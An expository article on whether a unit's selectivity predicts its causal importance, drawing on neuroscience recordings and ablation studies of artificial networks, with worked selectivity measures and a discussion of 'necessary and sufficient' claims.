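# Selectivity and causal importance of single units in brains and neural networks

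## The inference from what a unit prefers to what it does

Neuroscientists commonly describe a brain cell by what makes it fire, such as an edge at a certain angle, leftward motion or a face. Researchers describe the parts of artificial neural networks in much the same way. Selectivity is the degree to which a unit's response differs between stimuli, where "unit" means one neuron in a brain, or one neuron or feature map in an artificial network. Causal importance is a separate property, the degree to which changing the unit's activity affects recognition or some other behaviour. Researchers often treat evidence of selectivity as evidence of causal importance, and several decades of experiments bear on when this inference holds and when it fails.

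### How researchers find what a unit prefers

To record from a neuron, a physiologist places a fine electrode in or beside it and counts the brief electrical pulses (action potentials, or spikes) that it fires while an animal or a patient looks at one stimulus after another. The count varies even when the stimulus stays the same, so the experimenter shows each stimulus several times and averages the counts. Plotting that average against a property of the stimulus, such as the direction in which a pattern moves, gives a tuning curve. In *Sense and the Single Neuron*, a review of how neural activity relates to perception, Parker and Newsome (1998) call a neuron tuned if its response peaks at one value, or a narrow range of values, and declines steadily away from it. Auditory nerve fibres have such a peak for sound frequency, and cells in the visual cortex may have one for the orientation of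 a line or the direction of motion.

The value at the peak is called the neuron's "preferred" stimulus. This is only the stimulus that evoked the strongest response among those the experimenter tried, so the label will be misleading if the cell's best stimulus was never tested.

Two regions of the primate brain matter most for experiments on this subject. In the middle temporal area (MT), most neurons prefer a direction of motion. Inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the late stage of object vision, and its neurons respond to much more complicated things. In *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, Gross (2002) recalls that in the early 1970s he and his colleagues reported IT neurons that fired selectively to hands and faces. IT also contains face patches, regions a few millimetres wide where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects.

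An artificial unit has a numerical activation instead of a firing rate. To compute it, the network multiplies each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest designs each layer takes its input from the one before. The first layer of an image classifier receives the pixels, and the last gives a score for each class. Many image networks apply the same small filter at every position. The outputs of one filter form a feature map, also called a channel, and researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit.

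To find what a unit in an artificial network prefers, a researcher runs thousands of labelled images through the network and records the unit's activations, or has a computer synthesise the image that activates the unit most. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) write that units in early layers usually respond to edges, those in later layers to complex textures, and those in the final layer to particular categories of object, a progression that resembles the one along the brain's pathway for object vision. They add that the preferred pattern of a unit in the intermediate layers does not always have a meaningful description in words.

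### The inference, and Barlow's case for it

If a cell in IT fires strongly for faces and hardly at all for fruit, an observer could use its firing to tell faces from fruit. The recording does not establish that the cell serves face recognition. For that, later stages of the brain must also use the firing, and the animal's recognition must depend on it to some extent. A tuning curve contains no information about the readout, which is how later stages weight and combine the activity of many units. Parker and Newsome regard selectivity as essential for analysing sensory input, but they warn that its presence "does not by itself establish a specific role for that neuron in perception".

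The British vision scientist Horace Barlow made the best-known case for reading function from single cells. His case followed work on the frog by Jerome Lettvin and his associates, who reported in 1959 that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different, specific pattern of light in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) calls this "feature extraction", a first step towards recognising more complex patterns, and admits he was sceptical of the claims when he first heard them.

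Barlow went much further in his 1972 article "Single Units and Sensation", which proposed a neuron doctrine in five "dogmas", reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. The first is that a description of a single nerve cell's activity, its influence on other cells and its response to theirs is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. The second is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as fully as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The third, which matters less here, concerns how experience and development shape a neuron's trigger feature (the pattern that sets it off). The fourth and boldest is that what a person perceives at any moment corresponds to the activity of a few of the many cells at the high levels of the system, each of which stands for something in the world about as complex as what a single word can name. The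 fifth is that when such a neuron fires fast, its trigger feature is very probably present.

Barlow called these dogmas speculative, but if the fourth is right, a cell's function follows almost directly from its preference. The few cells that fire when a monkey sees a face are then the physical counterpart of seeing it, so the percept should vanish when they fall silent and appear when something other than a face drives them. According to *The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry* (2013), the search for neurons whose firing correlates with specific percepts has been neurophysiology's "holy grail" ever since. Because that search produces only correlations, it cannot test whether silencing or driving the cells changes the percept.

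The vision theorist David Marr objected to the first dogma on other grounds, in an imagined conversation at the end of his book *Vision*. He accepted that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but he objected that the dogma leaves out the level of computational theory, an account of what the system computes and why. Even a complete list of trigger features would not provide that account.

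The rival view is that populations of cells carry the signal. Gross uses the example of a grandmother to describe the two extremes. In one scheme, a "grandmother cell" responds to her and to nothing else. In the other, which he calls ensemble coding, one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, another to several different old women, and only the pattern across the whole group is specific to her. On this view, a single cell's preference is a poor guide to its role, because the same cell helps represent many things. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had already described the basis of the mind in 1940 as a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow's view was between the extremes. According to Gross, he thought that one cell could never represent all the aspects of a percept, and he proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells, so named because there are more cardinals than popes,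 represent each one.

The phrase "grandmother cell" comes from a joke about an experiment. Around 1969 Lettvin told his students at MIT about a neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon gets the result that the inference predicts by removing the complete set. Gross points out that many grandmother cells might share the same response, so a person who lost one or two might still have the percept. Such cells would be redundant, meaning that several carry the same usable signal and removing one changes little. Even the most extreme single-cell theory therefore does not predict that any single cell is indispensable.

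Real face cells fit neither extreme well. Gross reports that even the most selective of them usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of individual faces, and that they often differ in which aspects of a face affect them. He takes this to suggest that the cells form specialised ensembles. But this evidence is about how the cells respond, and it doesn't show what would happen to a monkey that lost them.

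### Two findings that invite the inference

The most famous selective neurons were recorded in people. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each subject whose picture had activated at least one unit. They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were clusters of neurons that the electrode could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

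One neuron in a patient's hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, fired to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It averaged nearly five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after her picture appeared, compared with about 0.02 in the 700 milliseconds before a picture. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume and her written name. Visual features shared by the pictures cannot explain this range of responses. In the *New Scientist* article *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'*, Gosline (2005) wrote that the results pointed back to a long-dismissed theory tying single neurons to individual concepts. Quian Quiroga later named such neurons "concept cells", according to *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* in *Nautilus*.

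Quian Quiroga and colleagues are more cautious. Some of the units responded to two different people, and the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of possible images in half an hour. They reason that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell represents more than one thing. They also note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides do not generally have trouble perceiving images. This counts against the idea that the Aniston cell lets its owner see Aniston's face, and the researchers lean towards a role in long-term memory. The patients' task does not support a perceptual role either, because they only had to press a key to indicate whether a picture contained a human face, which does not require an Aniston cell.

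The artificial counterpart is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character) in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels for whether a review was favourable. When they then used the network's activity to classify film reviews, they found one unit whose value was high after positive reviews and low after negative ones, with a clear gap between. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

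Radford and colleagues concluded that that one number contained almost everything the network retained about sentiment. The comparison shows only that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is available. It doesn't show how well they would do without it, and they might hold much of the same information in a more scattered form. The researchers also supplied the threshold, while the network only predicted text and had no decision about sentiment to make. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) nonetheless goes directly from what the unit prefers to what it does, describing the single node as "responsible for the decision about sentiment".

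Unlike the recordings from patients, this study included an intervention. Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match, although the negative ones sometimes contained a cheerful sentence. So setting the unit by hand influences the output. Radford and colleagues did not report what happens when the unit is removed.

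### Taking activity away and adding it

Parker and Newsome list seven criteria that a set of neurons should meet before anyone claims that it plays a critical part in a perceptual event. Some can be tested by recording alone. For example, the neurons' firing must differ between the stimuli reliably enough to account for the subject's accuracy. Two require intervention. Interfering directly with the neurons' firing should change the subject's perceptual responses, and removing some or all of the neurons should cause a measurable deficit, however slight or brief.

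The oldest way to remove activity from a brain is a lesion, which destroys tissue. Inactivation silences tissue reversibly, giving the brain less time to reorganise to compensate. Experimenters silence tissue with a drug such as muscimol, by cooling it, or by shining light on neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins. The standard way to add activity is microstimulation, which passes small currents through an electrode to activate the neurons near its tip.

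Depending on the method, these tools affect anywhere from hundreds to millions of cells, so the result describes a group of neighbouring cells and not the single neuron whose tuning curve the experimenter measured. MT and the face patches suit these experiments because nearby cells there tend to have similar preferences, so a current that activates a whole cluster still favours mostly one preference. Where neighbouring cells have unrelated preferences, the same current would activate a mixture of them. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues described removing single neurons from living brains as technically difficult, and looked to two-photon stimulation, which aims light at chosen cells, to change that.

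In an artificial network, the experimenter can alter exactly one unit. Ablation means removing a unit's influence by fixing its activity, usually at zero or at its mean. The researcher then runs the same images through the network again, with all other weights unchanged, and compares the accuracy with what it was before. The choice of value can matter because later layers have adjusted to the unit's usual level of activity. If that level is around 5, fixing the unit at zero removes both the level and the variation around it, while fixing it at the mean removes only the variation. The researcher can just as easily add activity by setting the unit to a high value, as Radford and colleagues did. The network does not change between trials, and the researcher can repeat the procedure for each unit in turn, which no physiologist can do in a monkey.

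That precision makes it possible to test the inference directly. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, asked whether "cat neurons", which are active only for pictures of cats, matter more to an image classifier than neurons whose responses make no obvious sense. The same comparison applies, more roughly, to a patch of cortex. A researcher computes a selectivity score from the responses alone, then perturbs the unit or patch and measures what changes. If the inference is sound, high scores should go with large effects, and those effects should match what the unit or patch prefers. For example, silencing face cells should impair judgements of faces but not of cars, and stimulating them should make the subject more likely to report a face.

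## How selectivity is measured, and why the measures disagree

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use many selectivity scores, which often rank the same units differently. If removing a "highly selective" unit makes no difference, the choice of score may be part of the reason.

### The main scores

The simplest scores compare average responses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used a class selectivity index for the units of image classifiers. They averaged each unit's activity over all the test images of each class, then took the highest class mean (μ_max) and the mean over all the other classes (μ_−max):

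$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The index is 0 if the unit's average response is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for one class only.

The face selectivity index (FSI) has the same form, with faces in place of the best class and non-face objects in place of the rest:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{R_{face} - R_{object}}{R_{face} + R_{object}}$$

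The face-selectivity index, (faces − objects) / (faces + objects), depends only on the ratio of the two responses. The usual cut-off is one third, at which a unit responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects. Physiologists apply this cut-off to neurons, and *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* applies it to artificial units. Physiologists normally subtract a neuron's baseline firing first, so a stimulus that suppresses the neuron produces a negative response. The index can then fall outside its usual range of −1 to 1. For example, responses of +5 to faces and −4 to objects would give an index of 9. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* sets the index to 1 in such cases, and to −1 when the signs are reversed.

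Neither index takes account of how much the responses vary within a category. The score d′ ("d-prime") does, because it divides the difference between the means by the typical spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{face} - \mu_{object}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{face} + \sigma^2_{object})/2}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of responses within a category, so a d′ of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The names of the measures vary between papers. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* calls the d′ formula "FSI", so its values cannot be compared with those of the ratio above.

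A significance test classifies each unit as selective or not. The same paper on untrained networks counts a unit as face-selective if its responses to faces are significantly higher than its responses to every other class (p < 0.001). The result also depends on the amount of data, because a test with enough images will detect even a tiny preference, while one with few trials may miss a real preference. "Untuned" in a physiology paper therefore often means only "not significantly tuned".

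Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about the class, C, from the unit's response, R:

$$I(C;R) = H(C) - H(C \mid R)$$

H(C) is the observer's uncertainty about the class before seeing the response, and H(C | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options.

To calculate a unit's precision score, researchers take only the images that activate it most strongly and find what share of them belong to a single class. Bolei Zhou and colleagues used the top 60 images for each unit, and called the unit an "object detector" if more than 75% of them showed the same thing.

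### A worked example

Suppose there are ten equally likely classes and no noise. Unit A responds at 9 to one class and at 1 to the other nine. Its index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Unit B responds at 9 to five classes and at 1 to the other five. Its highest class mean is also 9, but the mean over the remaining nine classes is (4 × 9 + 5 × 1)/9, or about 4.56, so its index is about 0.33.

Mutual information reverses the order. An observer who knows nothing about the image starts with log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty. A responds at 9 one time in ten, and the observer then knows the class. The other nine times, nine classes are still possible, which leaves 3.17 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits, so A supplies about 0.47 bits. Whatever B's response, five classes are still possible, which leaves 2.32 bits, so B supplies 1 bit. The less selective unit therefore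 carries about twice as much information about the class. Identifying all ten classes takes nine units like A but only four like B, provided each of the four has a suitably chosen set of five classes.

Now add a unit C, which responds at 5.1 to one class and at 4.9 to the rest.

| Unit | Responses | Class selectivity index | Information | Precision for best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 to one class, 1 to nine | 0.8 | 0.47 bits | 100% |
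| B | 9 to five classes, 1 to five | 0.33 | 1 bit | about 20% |
| C | 5.1 to one class, 4.9 to nine | 0.02 | 0.47 bits | 100% |

Without noise, C is as informative as A, because any difference is enough to tell the classes apart. If the responses vary with a standard deviation of 1, A has a d′ of 8 and loses almost no information, while C has a d′ of 0.2 and is nearly useless. A ratio of means is therefore a poor substitute for information, since it undervalues B regardless of noise and undervalues C when noise is low.

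In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, researchers left single neurons out of a decoder, a program that infers the stimulus from the activity of a group. A neuron's selectivity for orientation strongly predicted its contribution in large groups, but barely in small ones. A neuron that responds to only one of eight directions is very informative about that direction, but on its own it can't help the decoder tell the other seven apart. A narrow preference is therefore more useful in a large group, where other neurons cover the remaining directions.

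*Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex* (Sun and Barbour, 2017) compared auditory cortex's first response to a sound, which is not very selective, with the highly selective sustained response that follows. Despite the difference in selectivity, the population carried similar information about the sound in both periods, and the amount depended almost completely on the total number of spikes.

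### Classes, features and detectors

Class selectivity depends on the labels the experimenter chose. A unit may instead be selective for a feature, such as an edge at one angle or a striped texture. A unit sharply tuned to stripes would respond to zebras, tigers and deckchairs, so its class selectivity index could be modest. Morcos and colleagues measured only class selectivity, and they caution that their results may not apply to feature selectivity.

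The opposite mistake is to call a unit a detector for a class when it responds to some feature that is more common in that class than in others. Such a unit shows a preference for the class, because its average response to the class is higher, but a detector has to respond to most members of its class and to little else.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, tested how well units described as object detectors detect objects. They used AlexNet, a much-studied image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded the responses of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers (hidden layers lie between input and output) to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. By the common scores, many units looked almost perfectly selective. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239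 units they examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9.

One unit seemed to be a Monarch butterfly detector because its index was 0.92 and 98% of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarchs. But the 1,241 Monarch photographs were spread over its entire activation range, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. No unit in the sample responded more to every member of a class than to everything else. The closest unit also preferred Monarchs, but only 8% of the Monarch photographs activated it more than every non-Monarch photograph did.

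Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, and report that more than 99% of the photographs above it were not Monarchs. This figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. Even if a threshold admitted every Monarch and just 10% of the other photographs, about 98% of the photographs above it would not be Monarchs. The 8% is better evidence, but it is also a harsh standard, since one odd picture among some 720,000 can lower it.

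The researchers then checked units that Zhou's group had labelled bus detectors in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The labels came from a method called Network Dissection, which compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that people have marked as a bus, and requires an overlap of only 4%. Of the 100 test images that activated each unit most, at most 58 showed buses, and for several units none did. Only 300 of the 100,000 test images were of buses, so 58 is far above chance. The best of these units are clearly selective for buses but unreliable as detectors.

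The scores also agreed poorly with each other. Across the AlexNet units, the correlation between the class selectivity index and precision was 0.38. Only 11% of the top 100 images for the hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, came from one class. One reason is that a unit's response to many photographs is zero, so its average for most classes is close to zero and a few strong responses can produce a high index. Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a unit that responds to only one image has an index of 1. Another AlexNet unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

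Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers synthesised images for units in two of the hidden layers. Fewer than 5% of these units had images in which at least 80% of viewers recognised an object. For one such unit, every viewer saw dogs and the photograph that produced the strongest response showed a retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

### Four scores and a lesion ranking in one network

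These comparisons use responses alone. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, a short conference abstract, added a comparison with the effects of removal. They worked with a VGG-16 network that had learned to recognise faces and to categorise objects, and they applied four criteria for face selectivity:

- an FSI above 0.3, slightly below the usual one third
- a d′ above 0.65, over three times the 0.2 that the monkey study *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* required
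- a rank-sum test with a threshold of 0.001
- a set of t-tests comparing faces with each other category in turn, all of which the unit had to pass

The criteria also gave different estimates of how common face selectivity is. When Lado and Dobs treated each position within a feature map separately, the FSI classed up to 20% of positions as face-selective, and the other three criteria at most 3%. For whole feature maps, d′ gave the highest share, at up to 35%. Averaging over a map's positions gave fewer selective maps than taking the maximum. Only the FSI showed a clear rise in selectivity towards the deeper layers. Any such percentage has to be read with its formula and cut-off in mind. This includes the well-known figure from *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006), which describes 97% of visually responsive neurons in one face patch as strongly face selective.

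Lado and Dobs ranked the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer by the effect of lesioning them, then compared each score with that ranking. The FSI came closest, but its correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The correlation is presumably negative because rank 1 is the most important map. The other three scores gave rankings similar to one another, but different from both the FSI's and the lesion ranking.

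Lado and Dobs also took 96 maps chosen by each score and trained a simple linear classifier to identify 100 people from the maps' activity. Accuracy was very similar for all four scores. The maps chosen by each score therefore contain information about whose face it is, even though none of the scores predicts well which maps matter most when removed. Lado and Dobs report no comparison with 96 maps picked at random, so the similar accuracies might only mean that this information is widespread in the layer. A newly trained classifier can also use information that the network's own later layers do not use. The results come from one architecture and one category, and they need to be repeated in others before they can justify preferring the FSI.

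### How an untuned neuron can add information

All the scores so far describe one unit at a time, and a unit can be useful to a population while scoring zero on all of them. Suppose that a tuned neuron fires 12 spikes on average for faces and 10 for objects, and that fluctuations in the animal's alertness shift its count with a standard deviation of 2. Its d′ is 1. A second neuron averages 10 spikes for both, so it carries no information about faces by itself, but the same fluctuations shift its count by the same amount. Subtracting the second count from the first cancels the fluctuations and leaves 2 for a face and 0 for an object on every trial. In practice each neuron also has its own noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, d′ is 0.97 for the tuned neuron alone and 2.8 for the difference between the two.

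Zylberberg (2017), in *Untuned but not irrelevant*, analysed this effect mathematically. He used model neurons with no tuning at all, because neurons that seem untuned in experiments might have weak tuning that the experimenter missed. The model neurons still added information when their variability was correlated with that of the tuned neurons. The effect held for a range of population sizes and patterns of correlation. Under some conditions, replacing some of the tuned neurons with untuned ones improved the code. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, leaving out the untuned neurons made decoding worse.

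Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017), in *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, found the same kind of contribution in monkeys remembering a location. They searched for small groups of prefrontal neurons from which a decoder could best read the remembered location. These groups reached nearly the maximum performance and often included poorly selective neurons, which helped by changing the pattern of correlations in the group. Correlations could also impair decoding, depending on the size of the group and the tuning of its members.

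The experimenters built the decoders in these studies, and the recordings do not show whether the brain's own readout uses untuned neurons in the same way.

### The fairest score for a causal test

A fair test of whether selectivity predicts causal effect would use the mutual information between a unit's response and the distinction that the task requires. That distinction is the class for a classifier, and face versus non-face for a monkey reporting whether it saw a face. In a two-way task, d′ is a reasonable substitute if the responses have a similar, roughly bell-shaped spread in both categories, and it needs far fewer trials to estimate. The class selectivity index is still worth testing because it is closest to what people mean by a "cat neuron". Morcos and colleagues used both the index and mutual information in their ablation comparisons, so any failure to predict the effects of ablation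 there can't be blamed on the index alone.

Mutual information is the candidate on theoretical grounds, but the evidence for it is not yet strong. Lado and Dobs did not test it, and in their network the FSI, a simple ratio, matched the lesion ranking better than d′ did. Like a tuning curve, mutual information does not account for the readout.

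## Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

Researchers must define a unit's causal importance before they can compare it with the unit's selectivity score. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object that researchers studying artificial networks often assume that a property of a single neuron matters to the network's behaviour, and they ask for hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong. "Face cells are necessary for face recognition" is too vague because it doesn't specify which cells, which task, the state of the rest of the brain, or what the experimenter substitutes for the cells' normal activity.

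### What a claim of necessity has to specify

Let P_T(b) be performance on task T when the system is in background state b. Let P_T(S ← a; b) be performance when an experimenter holds a group of units S at activity a. The other units keep their connections, but their activity is free to change in response. The effect of the removal is the drop in performance:

$$\Delta_T(S, a, b) = P_T(b) - P_T(S \leftarrow a;\ b)$$

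Under the strict definition, S is necessary for T if removing S reduces performance on T to chance. Most experimenters use a weaker definition, which requires only a reliable drop in performance. If removing S lowers a monkey's accuracy on a two-way choice from 90% to 80%, where chance is 50%, S is necessary only in the weaker sense.

The answer can change if any term in the formula changes. Silencing one face patch might impair a monkey's ability to tell two people apart but not its ability to tell a face from a fruit, while silencing every face patch in both hemispheres might impair both. The replacement activity also matters, because a drug that silences cells removes their signal, whereas a current that scrambles their firing replaces it with a misleading one, which may do more harm.

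The background state includes the time since the damage, because the brain can compensate during recovery. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, cite comparisons in which rapid, reversible silencing caused deficits that lesions of the same structure did not. Perturbation can also overstate a region's role, because a distant area that loses its input from the damaged or silenced region may stop working normally, an effect called diaschisis. Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, warn that this effect can mislead experimenters about the site they perturbed.

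Negative results depend just as much on the conditions tested. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that it is not necessary for retrieving a memory, yet it can be sufficient. Such studies show that the area is not needed under the conditions they tested, but it may still matter under others.

### A unit, a group or a property

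As with grandmother cells, redundancy makes it unlikely that any single unit is strictly necessary. A group can be necessary even if none of its members is, so finding that one cell is dispensable is weak evidence that the group is.

To find out whether a network needs selective units at all, researchers have to train one in which selectivity can't develop and see whether it still learns the task. Deleting all the selective units from a trained network doesn't answer this question, because it also removes anything those units do that is unrelated to their preference, and the remaining weights were learned with those units in place.

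### Sufficiency in isolation and in context

Writing for The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay points out in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that a mouse cannot cry without vocal cords or lungs, so no brainstem structure is sufficient for crying on its own. A stimulation experiment can show only that activating the structure produces or shifts the behaviour given the current state of the rest of the animal, which experimenters rarely know in full. Lindsay's main example is neuromodulators, chemicals that can drastically change how a circuit works. If their levels differ between two experiments, stimulating the same site may have different effects.

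In an artificial network, a researcher can come closer to isolating a unit by ablating all the other units in its layer and measuring what the network can still do. Even then, the result depends on the layers before and after.

Researchers also call a unit "sufficient" when a decoder can do the task from its activity alone. The sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient in this sense, but decoding shows only what information a unit carries. To test causal sufficiency, Radford and colleagues set the unit's value by hand, and the tone of the generated reviews changed.

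### Contribution and specificity

Necessity depends on one background state, usually the intact system. Contribution averages the effect of removing a unit u over many states of the other units:

$$C_T(u) = \sum_b w(b)\,\Delta_T(u, a, b)$$

The weights w(b) add up to 1, and Shapley values, from game theory, are one way to choose them. A unit with a redundant partner can have a positive contribution even if removing it from the intact system has no effect, because the average includes states in which the partner is missing.

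Testing whether a deficit is specific requires comparing tasks. If silencing a patch lowers accuracy by 10 points for faces and 9 for cars, the patch is necessary for face recognition in the weak sense, but the deficit is hardly specific to faces. The two tasks also have to be about equally hard. If the car task is so easy that a drowsy monkey can still do it, a general loss of alertness will look like a specific loss of face recognition.

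### Mackie, Pearl and Woodward on causes

In 1965 J. L. Mackie proposed that what people call a cause is usually an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the effect. Hunting in zebrafish larvae is a good example. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* reports that activating single cells in the pretectum, a visual region of the midbrain area, could make a larva start hunting with no prey present. The cell's firing is insufficient by itself, because the fish also needs working motor circuits and muscles. It is a necessary part of the set, because those circuits and muscles would not have started a hunt by themselves. The set is unnecessary, because real prey can set off a hunt through other cells.

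Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, replaced the yes-or-no question with two probabilities. Suppose an experimenter silences a face patch on randomly chosen trials, and a monkey is correct on 90% of trials with the patch active (p₁) and 70% with it silenced (p₀). The probability of necessity (PN) concerns the trials on which the patch was active and the monkey was right. It is the chance that the monkey would have been wrong if the patch had been silent. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns the trials on which the patch was silent and the monkey was wrong. It is the chance that the monkey would have been right if the patch had been active. If silencing never turns an error into a correct answer, then:

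$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.22 \qquad PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.67$$

Lucky guesses can violate that assumption. Without it, the same data show only that PN is between 0.22 and 0.33 and that PS is between 0.67 and 1. Either way, most of the monkey's correct answers did not depend on activity in the patch, but that activity would have prevented most of the errors made without it.

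In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward defines causes through interventions. X is a cause of Y if, in some background circumstances, intervening on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and it must not coincide with other causes of Y. Microstimulation could fail this test if a monkey feels the current and treats it as a cue.

Woodward later added the idea of causal specificity. A radio's on/off switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but only the dial gives fine control over the station. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a dial-like effect in monkeys sorting sounds into categories. Stimulating cells in one auditory area, AL, biased the monkeys towards the choice that matched the stimulated site's preferred frequency, but stimulating a second area, ML, did not. The match also makes it less likely that the monkeys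 were merely reacting to the feel of the current, since that alone would not push their choices in different directions depending on the site.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

In the late 1970s Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss defined a command neuron as a cell whose activity is necessary and sufficient for a specific behaviour, as they recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). According to Nature (2018), about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience use the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists misapply it. By their count, which Neurocritic (2018) reports in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, only three command neurons meet the strict definition, one each in the lobster, the sea slug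 *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

The argument, as Anderson and Sternberg restate it, begins with formal logic, where "A is necessary and sufficient for B" means that A and B always go together. For example, a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. They reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one in which removing something stops a process and one in which adding it starts the process. The logical sense fits causes poorly anyway. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls the standard theory, if a neuron's firing is sufficient for an animal to flee, then fleeing is necessary for the firing.

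The Yoshiharas then point out that a gene can be sufficient for a process without being necessary, because other genes can do the same job. This is a weak premise, since logic also allows a condition to be sufficient without being necessary. For example, being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, but not necessary. Their stronger argument is that experiments cannot prove the negatives that the logical sense requires, such as that no other gene is necessary. Anderson and Sternberg agree, but say that the experimental sense never implied such negatives.

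Manipulating a population of neurons can also give ambiguous results, because activating the population may produce the behaviour through some of the cells, while silencing it stops the behaviour through others. Anderson and Sternberg accept this and suggest the wording "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". They admit the ambiguity remains even for the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in the fruit fly. Activating one neuron might be enough to start feeding, while preventing feeding might require silencing both.

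The Yoshiharas also object that necessity can be trivial. If an animal loses the neurons that control its legs, it may become less aggressive because it is less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg respond by distinguishing permissive from instructive causes. Fuel is permissive, because a car stops without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either stops the car, so only an experiment that adds something can distinguish them.

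The Yoshiharas propose replacing "necessary" and "sufficient" with "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg see this as swapping one shorthand for another, and they have a point, because calling something "indispensable" requires the same details about task, background and replacement activity as calling it "necessary". Their defence of the original terms works for papers that supply those details.

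It does not answer Gomez-Marin (2017), who objects in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* to what researchers infer from the experiments. In the reasoning he criticises, a circuit is necessary for a behaviour if silencing it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. A circuit that passes both tests is taken to be the cause of the behaviour and so to explain it. He argues that the experiments show only that a scientist's intervention is enough to reproduce or block the behaviour in a particular setting. Borrowing from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, he calls the conditions "relatively sufficient" and "contingent necessary". He also says that most such claims hold only on average, across many trials and animals.

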